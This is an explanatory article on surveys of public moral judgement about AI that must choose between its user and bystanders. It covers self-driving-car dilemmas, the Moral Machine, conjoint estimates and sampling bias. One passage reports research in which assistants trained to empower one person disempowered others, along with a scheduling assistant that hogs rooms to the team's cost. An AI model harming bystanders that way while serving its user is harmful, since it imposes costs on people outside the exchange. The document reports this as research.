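# Public moral judgements on AI that must choose between its user and bystanders

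## What the surveys ask and how they measure it

An AI system can harm one person by acting for another. For more than a decade, researchers, pollsters and companies have asked the public how such systems should settle these conflicts, and the largest of their surveys concern self-driving cars. AI assistants such as chatbots raise similar conflicts. Their makers have to choose what an assistant does by default, when nobody has given it a specific instruction on the point, and public opinion is one thing they might consult. But no survey of comparable size seems to have asked about conflicts between an assistant's user and a stranger, so applying the findings about cars to assistants requires an argument.

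*If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* is a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, a think tank on the ethics of robots. In its scenario, a self-driving car reaches a tunnel, and a child is in its path. The car can continue straight and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

One example involving an assistant comes from a list of everyday tasks in *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users. A tenant asks for a letter disputing what the landlord kept from a deposit. The assistant has only the tenant's account of the state of the flat and never hears from the landlord. If the account is honest, the letter recovers the tenant's own money, but if it is false, the assistant helps the tenant take money from the landlord.

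The tunnel case specifies who dies under each choice, but in the letter case the assistant does not know whether there is a victim. For assistants, that uncertainty is often most of the problem. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), an early set of surveys on self-driving cars, acknowledges that its scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes.

### Owner, user and bystander

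The user is the person an AI system acts for, such as the passenger in the car or the tenant with the letter. A bystander is someone outside the exchange between user and system whom the system's action may harm. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses the wider term "non-user", which also covers people whose information an assistant merely handles.

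An AI assistant can harm bystanders without bad intent or a dramatic moment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team struggles to coordinate its work. They also trained simulated assistants to increase one person's influence over a small grid world. A second simulated person lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the environments, depending on the conditions. Such cases have no equivalent of the mouth of the tunnel, which makes them awkward to turn into survey questions.

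In February 2015 the Open Roboethics Institute tried to isolate the role of ownership with a poll on care robots, open to any reader of the robotics site Robohub. According to the invitation, Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), people who wanted cars to protect their passengers had appealed to ownership: "I bought the car. It should protect me."

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to a poll about two patients. Emma is 68 and an alcoholic, cannot fetch things for herself, and orders the robot to bring her a drink, though her doctor advises her to quit. Jack is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, and orders the robot to bring him junk food. More than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to obey at least some of the time when the patient owned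 it, but fewer than half did when someone else owned it. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient who owned the robot answered "never" for a patient who did not.

Nobody outside the house is at risk in either case, so the poll cannot measure how people weigh a user against a bystander. The results do suggest that respondents treat giving the orders and owning the machine as separate considerations. This reading is tentative because the scenarios include the doctor's advice but no instruction from the owner, so respondents had to guess whether a hospital or a worried relative would object to the drink.

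The Institute also asked directly whether ownership should matter, and respondents split evenly. This result seems compatible with the earlier answers, although Robohub presents the two as a contrast. If only the half who think ownership matters had changed their answers, the total could still have dropped from above three quarters to below half.

A company that runs a chatbot is in roughly the same position as the hospital in Emma's case, since it controls the machine while somebody else gives the orders. US agency law has settled roles for humans who act for others. An agent owes undivided loyalty to the person they act for, called the principal, but is still personally liable for wrongs against third parties, such as fraud or negligence. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that these roles do not transfer cleanly to AI, because the firm that trains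 the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who builds on it and the user who prompts it all shape what it does, which leaves it unclear which of them is the principal.

### Four questions that look like one

A respondent who says that the car in the tunnel should kill its passenger might mean that the passenger's death is the morally right outcome, that engineers should build cars to act that way, that the law should require it, or that they would buy such a car. A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they may admire somebody who dies to save a child but deny that a government may impose that choice on every passenger.

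Bonnefon and colleagues found that people's answers differed depending on whether they were asked what is moral, what the law should enforce or what they would buy. In one of their surveys, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated their agreement with legally enforcing such sacrifices on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was below the midpoint in every scenario. When asked about buying, people leaned towards the car that protects its passengers. However, the item on programming asked for the *most moral* way to program the cars, so the answers mix a judgement about what is right with a judgement about what engineers should build.

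The distinction between judging a single case and choosing a default matters a great deal for assistants. Helping a dishonest tenant cheat a landlord is wrong, but an assistant cannot tell dishonest tenants from honest ones, and its default has to cover both. Someone can therefore consistently think that the cheat deserves no help and that assistants should write deposit letters anyway. A survey with questions only about the morality of the single case would miss the second view.

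The Open Roboethics Institute asked its readers how the car should react and, separately, who should decide. Separating the questions seems right, because a person can have a firm view about the tunnel and still think the passenger, or parliament, should choose.

### From the trolley to the questionnaire

The car dilemmas descend from the trolley problem. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1976 article gave the problem its name and started a large literature of variants. In surveys, about 90 percent of people choose to kill the one and save the five. Most of them disapprove of pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Small changes in the story can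 change people's answers, which is a reason for caution in basing policy on them.

In Foot's case the driver has no tie to anyone on the tracks. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave students at the University of Wisconsin a questionnaire with an earlier version, in which the lone person on the track was the switchman's own child. A car that can save either its passenger or a pedestrian is closer to Sharp's case, since the car already serves its passenger.

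Surveys of this kind often use a forced choice, in which respondents must pick one of the competing options. They cannot abstain or treat the parties equally, though some later experiments allowed equal treatment. The format resembles the situation being judged, since the car will hit someone whatever it does. Its weakness is that respondents who are torn must also pick, and their answers can't be distinguished from those of respondents who are sure.

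Respondents using a rating scale can give an option a middle score or score every option low. Researchers can easily combine ratings with choices. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, had people choose between two invented presidential candidates and then rate each from one to seven.

That study is also the standard reference for the conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of the options to estimate how much each one affects choices. The candidates differed in eight features, including religion, income, age and military service. Six features had six possible values and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. The 311 respondents compared six pairs each, so they saw at most 3,732 of them. That is too few to estimate the appeal of every candidate. But income was assigned at random, so rich and poor candidates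 were alike on average in everything else, and a difference in how often people chose them must come from income.

### Computing an average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues called the quantity they estimated the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one feature changes and the others vary at random. When the experimenter randomizes every feature independently, the calculation is a subtraction. As Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write it, with $Y = 1$ if the respondent chose the option and $Y = 0$ if not,

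$$\text{AMCE} = E[Y \mid \text{new value}] - E[Y \mid \text{reference value}].$$

In an invented example, a machine must take one of two actions, and respondents pick the one it should take. Each action harms one or five people, who are either users or bystanders. A computer randomly selects the number and the group separately for each action, with equal chances for each option. Some pairs therefore compare harming one user with harming one bystander, while others compare harming one bystander with harming five. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of times respondents chose an action when it appeared.

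| The action harms | One person | Five people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 62 | 30 | 46 |
| Bystanders | 74 | 34 | 54 |
| Average | 68 | 32 | 50 |

The average must be 50 percent, because respondents choose exactly one action from every pair. Moving the harm from users to bystanders raises the chance that an action is chosen from 46 to 54 percent, an AMCE of 8 percentage points. Raising the number of people harmed from one to five lowers that chance from 68 to 32 percent, an AMCE of minus 36 points. So these imaginary respondents favour users slightly and care much more about how many people are harmed.

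The table is consistent with 66 percent of respondents sparing the user whenever the choice is between one user and one bystander. The AMCE is only 8 because it also averages over pairs in which respondents mostly choose by how many people are on each side. It therefore doesn't measure the size of the majority that favours the user.

The 8-point figure also depends on the mix of cases. The gap between users and bystanders is 12 points when the action harms one person and 4 points when it harms five, so an equal mix gives 8. If nine in ten of these actions harmed one person, with the competing actions drawn as before, the AMCE would be 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4, or 11.2 points, even though no one's judgements had changed. Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that analysts could use the real-world distribution of features. For an AI assistant, that would require knowing how often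 each kind of conflict occurs.

An average can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose respondents favoured users by 20 points when one person was at stake and bystanders by 20 points when five were. The AMCE for who suffers the harm would be zero, even though it affected respondents' choices in both cases. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) explains that a feature with an AMCE near zero has a weak effect on average but may still matter a lot in combination with other features.

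### Who answers

This arithmetic doesn't show whose opinions the survey has measured. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a defined population, so that every member has a known chance of selection. They can then estimate the views of the whole population with a calculable margin of error, provided that most of the people they draw agree to answer. If many refuse, the respondents have partly selected themselves.

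For a quota sample, researchers recruit volunteers until the sample matches the population's proportions of age, sex or other traits. Generalizing from the sample requires assuming that volunteers answer as other people of the same age and sex would. That may be true, but meeting the quotas is no evidence that it is.

The Open Roboethics polls and the Moral Machine, the website behind the largest survey of car dilemmas, used self-selected samples, made up of readers and visitors who came of their own accord. Bonnefon and colleagues paid their participants 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and noted that its workers do not necessarily represent the US population. Samples like these support conclusions about the people in them but do not, on their own, support a statement like "most Americans think". If the researchers assigned the features or the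 wording at random, they can also show that changing these affected the participants' answers.

A very large number of respondents does not remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part. In a country where half of adults want cars to protect the passenger and half the pedestrian, a website might invite everyone to vote. If those who favour the passenger are more interested in the topic and twice as likely to take part, they will cast two thirds of the votes. With 1,000 votes, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points either way. With a million, it shrinks to about a tenth of a point, because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. The website's result would then be 66.7 percent, give or take 0.1, although the true figure is still 50. A probability sample of 1,000 in which everyone answered would land within about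 3 points of the true figure 19 times out of 20.

The tunnel poll's respondents included 93 men and 20 women. This imbalance could matter because Bonnefon and colleagues found that younger men were consistently keener on self-driving cars. A quota for sex would have fixed the ratio, but the women would still have been followers of a group devoted to robot ethics, and no one knows in which direction that pushes the result.

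Published surveys are often vague about whom their samples represent. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. The median sample had 607 participants, and 14 of the papers claimed to have a representative sample, but they used the word inconsistently. Even when a sample is described as nationally representative, its results for smaller groups may still be unreliable. The review cites British health surveys described this way in which the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1 percent in one set of results and 6 percent in another, while results for the majority showed no such discrepancy.

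## Surveys on cars that sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six online surveys between June and November 2015 and published the results in *Science* in June 2016. In the basic scenario, a self-driving car will hit pedestrians unless it swerves and kills its own passenger. The researchers call a car that minimises the number of deaths, whoever dies, "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges actions by their total consequences. A protective car instead saves its passenger, whatever happens to others.

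In the first survey, 76 percent of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Their median prediction of what cars would do was 70, so if anything they expected cars to favour passengers more than they thought was right.

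The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians who would be saved from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved and was already strong at five.

The 259 participants in the third survey imagined riding alone, with a coworker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a family member was on board, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale (95 percent confidence interval 54 to 66). However, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

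In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, to rate how moral each was, how much they wanted it in other people's cars and how likely they were to buy a car programmed that way. Programming the car to kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of buying.

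The last two surveys asked about legal regulation. In the fifth, 376 participants gave the sacrifice a median moral rating of 70, whether a human driver or a computer made it. They were more willing to legally require the sacrifice of computers than of human drivers, but average agreement was low even when a computer could save ten lives (confidence interval 33 to 46). In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate the programming and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties.

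### Approving of a car without wanting to own it

Bonnefon and colleagues interpret these answers as a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. For example, in an invented town of a million people, everyone owns a self-driving car, rides in it alone and also walks. Ten times a year, a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

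| The resident's own car | All other cars minimise casualties | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises casualties | 10 | 110 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 100 |

If all other cars minimise casualties, they never kill this resident on foot. The only danger comes from the resident's own car, and buying a protective one removes it. If all other cars protect their passengers, they kill 100 pedestrians a year, and the resident shares that risk whatever they drive. Buying a casualty-minimising car would add a risk equivalent to another 10 deaths a year. A protective car is therefore safer for its owner whatever other people buy, but if everyone buys one, 100 people die each year instead of 10.

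A person can consistently think casualty-minimising cars are morally better, want everyone else to have one, and still buy one that protects its passengers. Similarly, people vote for higher taxes without donating to the treasury. Buying the protective car need not be selfish, since the passengers may include the buyer's child, and most parents think they owe more to their own child than to a stranger.

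However, the participants didn't welcome a law requiring all cars to minimise casualties, even though the table implies that residents should, because it would cut everyone's risk from 100 to 10. The social dilemma therefore explains the answers about buying better than the answers about the law. Some participants may have objected to the state imposing a sacrifice that they admired. Others may have thought only about riding in the car. The table also omits the option of not buying a self-driving car, and in 2015 nobody had bought one.

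People may also be less tempted to buy a protective car than the headline result suggests. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants in the third survey who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car. Average car occupancy is well below 1.5, so most trips have only one occupant. A full car would also face the dilemma less often, because sacrificing its passengers would save lives only if even more pedestrians were in danger. However, participants in the fourth survey were reluctant to buy a casualty-minimising car even when only one passenger was at stake.

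### Could a law cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could cause more deaths than it prevents, because buyers might keep their conventional cars instead. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 percent of traffic accidents. In a country with 36,000 road deaths a year, a 90 percent cut in deaths would save 2,700 lives a month. If the law saved 100 lives a year in crashes where a car must choose whom to harm, it would take 27 years to make up for a one-month delay in full adoption.

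The figure of 100 is invented, but the real number is probably small because these dilemmas are rare. The argument is sound if the law delays adoption. The evidence for a delay is the drop from 59 to 21, which is a weak basis for a forecast. Participants gave both ratings in the same survey, after picturing a crash in which the car could sacrifice them. They had never seen such a car for sale or learned its price. There were no purchases to observe in 2015, whereas chatbot makers can observe what their users reward. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public issue and might not last.

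A law might also change the attitudes that the surveys measured. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang found evidence that the presence of a law can influence people's moral intuitions about a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people.

The participants were paid volunteers living in the United States, so 59 and 21 do not estimate demand among Americans in general. The sampling casts less doubt on the existence of a gap, because the same people gave both answers, but the gap's size could differ in the wider population. A study by Liu and Liu gives some support, since its participants were also keener to use protective cars and more willing to pay extra for them, according to *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021).

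Approval of a swerve may also depend partly on knowing exactly what it will achieve. Björn Meder and three colleagues asked people to choose between staying in lane and swerving when either action might or might not lead to a collision. People generally preferred the car to stay in its lane, according to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine being in the car, but not to imagine being a pedestrian in front of it. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned US participants to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Their first experiment set one passenger against one pedestrian, and the analysis included 609 people after the researchers excluded those who answered too slowly or too quickly for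 their condition. Among participants who imagined being the passenger, 32 percent chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 23 percent of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 31 percent of the observers.

People leaned towards saving themselves, but about two thirds of participants who imagined themselves as the passenger still chose their own death. This is hard to reconcile with the 23 percent approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found for sacrificing one passenger to save one bystander. The discrepancy is important because, with one life at stake on each side, only the difference between user and bystander is left to decide the choice.

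Frank and colleagues tested some possible explanations. When they reversed the scenario, so that the car would kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian, the results barely changed, so an aversion to swerving can't be the reason. The pedestrian's right of way can't be the reason either, because participants in a later experiment spared a jaywalker at a red light at least as often as someone using the crosswalk properly. The question format may matter more. Bonnefon and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with a sacrifice, so someone who thought the two deaths were equally bad could withhold agreement. Frank and colleagues made everyone click on one of two pictures. This difference could account for much of the discrepancy, though that is a guess.

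Answers also changed with details that seem morally irrelevant. People with five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian 22 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those with thirty seconds. Among respondents who imagined themselves as the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18 to 45 percent when Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front left seat to the back. The car had no steering wheel in either picture, but the researchers suspect that respondents held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

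Mayer and colleagues used the same three perspectives in four German experiments, two with mostly young student samples and two with online panel members who were just under 50 on average. Perspective had a strong effect in all four, but most of the panel members who imagined being the passenger would still sacrifice themselves for two or more pedestrians. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) reported a virtual driving study that included a self-sacrifice condition. Participants in that study also mostly spared the larger number of people.

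It costs nothing to be a hero in a questionnaire, so Mayer and colleagues checked whether people were trying to look good. In a fifth experiment, 1,380 participants imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should kill the five to save them. The others saw that statement next to a second one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody could work out an individual's view from this answer, but the researchers could recover the group's. If a share $\pi$ wants the car to kill the five, and a share $p$ was born in those two months, the share answering "both or neither" is

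$$s = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p).$$

According to German birth statistics, $p$ is 0.158. If nobody wanted to be saved when that meant the five passengers would die, 84 percent would answer "both or neither". If 40 percent wanted it, 57 percent would give that answer. The method's estimate was 40.1 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for the direct question. So about 60 percent preferred to die for the five passengers, and they do not seem to have said so just to impress the researchers. They could still be wrong about what they would want in a real emergency.

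### Choosing without knowing one's role

If people's answers depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car or on the road, one remedy is to have them answer without knowing which they would be. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this idea in a two-step experiment in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of ten people, one in a self-driving car and nine on the road. If the law made the car swerve, they had a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and if it made the car stay on course, a 9 in 10 chance. They were instructed to answer purely from self-interest. They then considered the policy question again without the veil.

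Almost anyone would answer the first question by choosing the lower chance of dying, so the second question is more informative. Participants who had done the exercise were more likely than a control group to favour saving the greater number. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) reports that neither anchoring on the first answer nor generic perspective-taking explains this effect, and argues that the findings support moral theories that judge actions by their consequences. That seems too strong, because the exercise already builds in much of such a theory by giving each life equal weight and asking people to maximise their odds of survival.

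Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the odds favour swerving, so selfish people choose it too. They wanted respondents to have even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that swerving and staying would be equally dangerous to them and a preference for swerving would have to come from something other than self-interest. Even odds, however, give the lone passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, whereas Huang and colleagues weight every person equally. It is also unclear whether participants assumed even odds, because they were told only that they "could be" the passenger or one of ten pedestrians.

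In their first experiment, 300 people divided a budget of £50,000 between a car that swerves to save ten pedestrians and one that stays on course to protect its passenger. Participants who imagined themselves only as the passenger gave the car that stays on course £10,040 more on average, although they rated the swerving car as more moral. This reproduces the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found. Participants who imagined that they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian did not show this gap, and gave the swerving car £30,027 more. A second experiment with another 300 people had similar results. In *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2025) found in three further experiments that moral approval of casualty-minimising cars was higher when respondents could be either the passenger or a pedestrian.

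Martin and colleagues present their purchase results as evidence against the claim that a law would delay adoption. But their scenario concerns a single car that might either carry the respondent or run them over. In a real market, the danger to a pedestrian comes from other people's cars, which a buyer cannot reprogram. A resident of the invented town who remembers that they are also a pedestrian has a reason to support the law, but is still safer in a car that protects its passengers. So the experiments do not show what buyers would do, only that a change of scenario can reverse the purchase intentions people state. This makes the fall from 59 to 21 seem even less reliable as a forecast.

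The studies above made people choose between the passenger and the pedestrians. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) added the option of sharing the risk. In its scenario, which had one passenger and three pedestrians, 239 Italians chose between three sets of survival chances. Minimising deaths gave the passenger a 1 percent chance and each pedestrian 99 percent. Protecting the passenger gave the passenger and one pedestrian 99 percent and the other two pedestrians 1 percent. Sharing the risk gave the passenger 42 percent and the pedestrians 38, 38 and 90 percent. Participants chose three times as they learned more about the situation. For the last choice, half were given the role of the passenger and half the role of a pedestrian in danger. The table shows the percentage choosing each option.

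| What participants knew | Minimise deaths | Share the risk | Protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the survival chances | 64 | 33 | 4 |
| Also who had which chance, but not their own role | 52 | 42 | 6 |
| That they were the passenger | 28 | 44 | 28 |
| That they were a pedestrian | 72 | 23 | 5 |

Minimising deaths gives 2.98 expected survivors, and sharing the risk gives 2.08. Many participants would therefore accept 0.9 fewer expected survivors to avoid condemning one person to almost certain death. Sharing the risk was the most popular option among the passengers, and a survey with only two options would have hidden this preference. The exact percentages deserve some caution because everyone answered the questions in the same order, and Bruno and colleagues conclude that the order in which people learn the facts seems to matter.

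A veil of ignorance does not always lead people to favour the greatest total benefit, either. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Google DeepMind researchers used one to study how people choose principles for AI systems. Participants tended to prioritise helping the worst-off, as Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*.

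## The Moral Machine: who answered and what they chose

Each of these experiments varied only a few features of an accident. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also wanted to weigh many features against each other and compare countries. An ordinary survey is too small for this, because a dozen features combine into millions of possible accidents, so they helped create the Moral Machine, a website that turned dilemmas about self-driving cars into a kind of game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by about 2.3 million people, or roughly 17 decisions each.

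The researchers knowingly gave up representative samples and accepted anyone who chose to take part, because recruiting such a sample in every country and testing nine features in each would have been close to impossible.

### Thirteen accidents per session

The site opened in June 2016, in English, and the researchers later added nine more languages. A visitor saw two drawings and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes have failed. One drawing shows it staying on course and the other shows it swerving, with skulls marking the people who die. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors could open a written description of each outcome and had no time limit. They answered by clicking on the outcome they preferred.

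Each session had 13 scenarios. A program filled each side with one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve scenarios had a theme, two each for species, age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of characters. If the theme was sex, the program might put a female athlete and a girl on one side and a male athlete and a boy on the other. If the theme was number, one side had the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. The remaining scenario was a random mix.

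For every themed scenario the program also drew three more features at random:

- which group would die if the car stayed on course
- whether both groups were pedestrians or one of them was in the car
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there was no signal

The first of these has two possible values and the other two have three each, so every line-up of characters has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions. With 1,421,927 possible line-ups, that makes about 25.6 million scenarios.

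After 13 decisions, visitors saw which characters they had spared and killed most often and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share this summary with friends. From October 2016, they could also fill in a questionnaire about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. The researchers inferred each visitor's country from their IP address.

### The nine preferences

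Awad and colleagues treated each group of characters as one observation, recorded whether the visitor had spared it, and estimated an AMCE for each of the nine features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values, which appear in the second column below.

| Preference | AMCE | Average share of choices in its favour (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 |
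| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 67.5 |
| Executives over homeless people | 0.35 | 67.5 |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 |

The third column follows from the second because of how the researchers paired the groups. Unlike the invented example in the first section, the comparisons behind these nine estimates always set one value of the feature against the other, such as passengers against pedestrians. One group's chance of being spared is then 100 percent minus the other's, and the share in favour is

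$$\frac{1 + \text{AMCE}}{2}.$$

The effect sizes still depend on the study's design. Awad and colleagues expected that the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status would have halved if they had given equal weight to pairs with the same kind of character on both sides, such as men against men.

### Passengers against pedestrians

The feature closest to a conflict between user and bystander ranks eighth out of nine by size of effect. Visitors favoured the bystander by only 55 to 45, and the effect of saving more lives was five times as large. Awad and colleagues call the preference weak and found it at similar strength in all three of their country clusters.

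The published AMCE of 0.10 could reflect a clear preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers that people use mainly as a tie-breaker, so it does not show that they hardly care about the distinction. The two groups in a themed scenario always differed in something else as well, such as age or number, and those differences often decided the choice. Suppose that respondents choose entirely by the other differences in four out of five scenarios, and that in the fifth, where those differences leave them undecided, 75 percent spare the pedestrians. The fifth scenario contributes a gap of 50 points and the others contribute nothing on average, so the AMCE is 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.10.

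When Frank and colleagues set one passenger against one pedestrian, in drawings adapted from the Moral Machine, most people spared the pedestrian. In a later experiment, adding a second passenger almost doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian. The distinction between passenger and pedestrian has a noticeable effect when the numbers are equal, but a difference in numbers seems to override it quite easily.

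The researchers also based the estimate only on scenarios without a crossing signal. Passengers can't cross a road illegally, so including signals would have mixed the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of obeying the law. The figure of 0.10 doesn't show whether people would protect a passenger at the expense of somebody who walked out against a red light. Nor does the preference for legal crossing, which comes from scenarios with pedestrians on both sides. Some of the passengers were also cats and dogs, because two scenarios in every session set humans against pets.

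The user in these drawings is only somebody sitting in the car. Nobody told visitors that the passengers had bought it or had been promised protection. Visitors judged the scene as outside observers, and it is hard to predict how their answers would change if they imagined being someone in it. Frank and colleagues' observers answered much like people who imagined being the passenger. In the first experiment by Mayer and colleagues, however, observers agreed with people who imagined being a pedestrian once five or more pedestrians were at risk, while those who imagined being the passenger remained more self-protective. Observers' answers therefore don't reliably fall midway between those of passengers and pedestrians.

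Awad and colleagues also left out any relationship between the visitor and the victims, saying their earlier surveys had found that it made little difference to moral judgements. This fairly describes what participants in those surveys called moral, but not what they said they would buy when a relative was on board.

The Moral Machine showed every death as certain and every character as correctly identified. The researchers admit this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe calls this simplification a fatal shortcoming. The philosopher Patrick Lin replies that most scientific experiments are artificial, and that researchers simplify problems to find out which principles people hold.

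Lin's defence works for a question like whether numbers matter, but less well for choosing a default. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites survey findings that, when outcomes are uncertain, people prefer a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produces the best result. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not choose an emergency stop, because the brakes had failed. Their preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine, so a designer who relied on the site alone could easily miss how attractive a simple, predictable rule becomes when nobody knows who will be hit.

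Visitors to the site could also use sliders to say how much each feature should count. Awad and colleagues report in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that 585,531 visitors did so. For passengers against pedestrians, the most common setting was the midpoint, which means treating them equally.

### Who came to the site

News of the Moral Machine spread by word of mouth and through the YouTubers PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, according to Scientific American. The researchers' information about their visitors comes from the 492,921 people, about one in five, who completed the demographic questionnaire. Around 70 percent were men. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and the most common age was 18.

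People who fill in an optional questionnaire may differ from those who skip it, so the researchers compared the preferences from sessions that ended with the questionnaire to those from the whole data set. The preferences had the same directions and similar sizes in both. This suggests that people who filled in the questionnaire answered the dilemmas much as other visitors did, but the comparison can't show how either group compares with people who never visited the site.

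The worldwide figures count every visitor equally, so countries with more visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, have more influence than many others. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues considered weighting every country equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population, which would give India and China far more influence. They thought each option was defensible but open to criticism, and did not reweight the sample. That seems reasonable as long as readers don't take the "global" figures as the opinion of humanity.

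They also argue that their visitors resemble the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to adopt them early. Such a sample could be an advantage for predicting sales, but it is a strange basis for deciding between a car's passengers and everyone else, because early adopters will mostly be the passengers. The cars also put pedestrians at risk, including those with no interest in the technology.

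### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. In an invented country, younger men, younger women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the adults. A website asks whether a car should spare a pedestrian or its passenger.

| Group | Share of adults (percent) | Share of volunteers (percent) | Weight | Volunteers who would spare the pedestrian (percent) |
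|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 25 | 60 | 0.42 | 40 |
| Younger women | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 60 |
| Older men | 25 | 15 | 1.67 | 60 |
| Older women | 25 | 5 | 5.00 | 80 |

Among the volunteers, 49 percent would spare the pedestrian. Weighting the answers to correct for the large share of younger men in the sample raises the figure to 60 percent. Each group's weight is its share of adults divided by its share of volunteers, so an older woman's answer counts five times and every group contributes a quarter of the total. If the volunteers in each group think like everyone else in it, 60 percent of all adults would spare the pedestrian.

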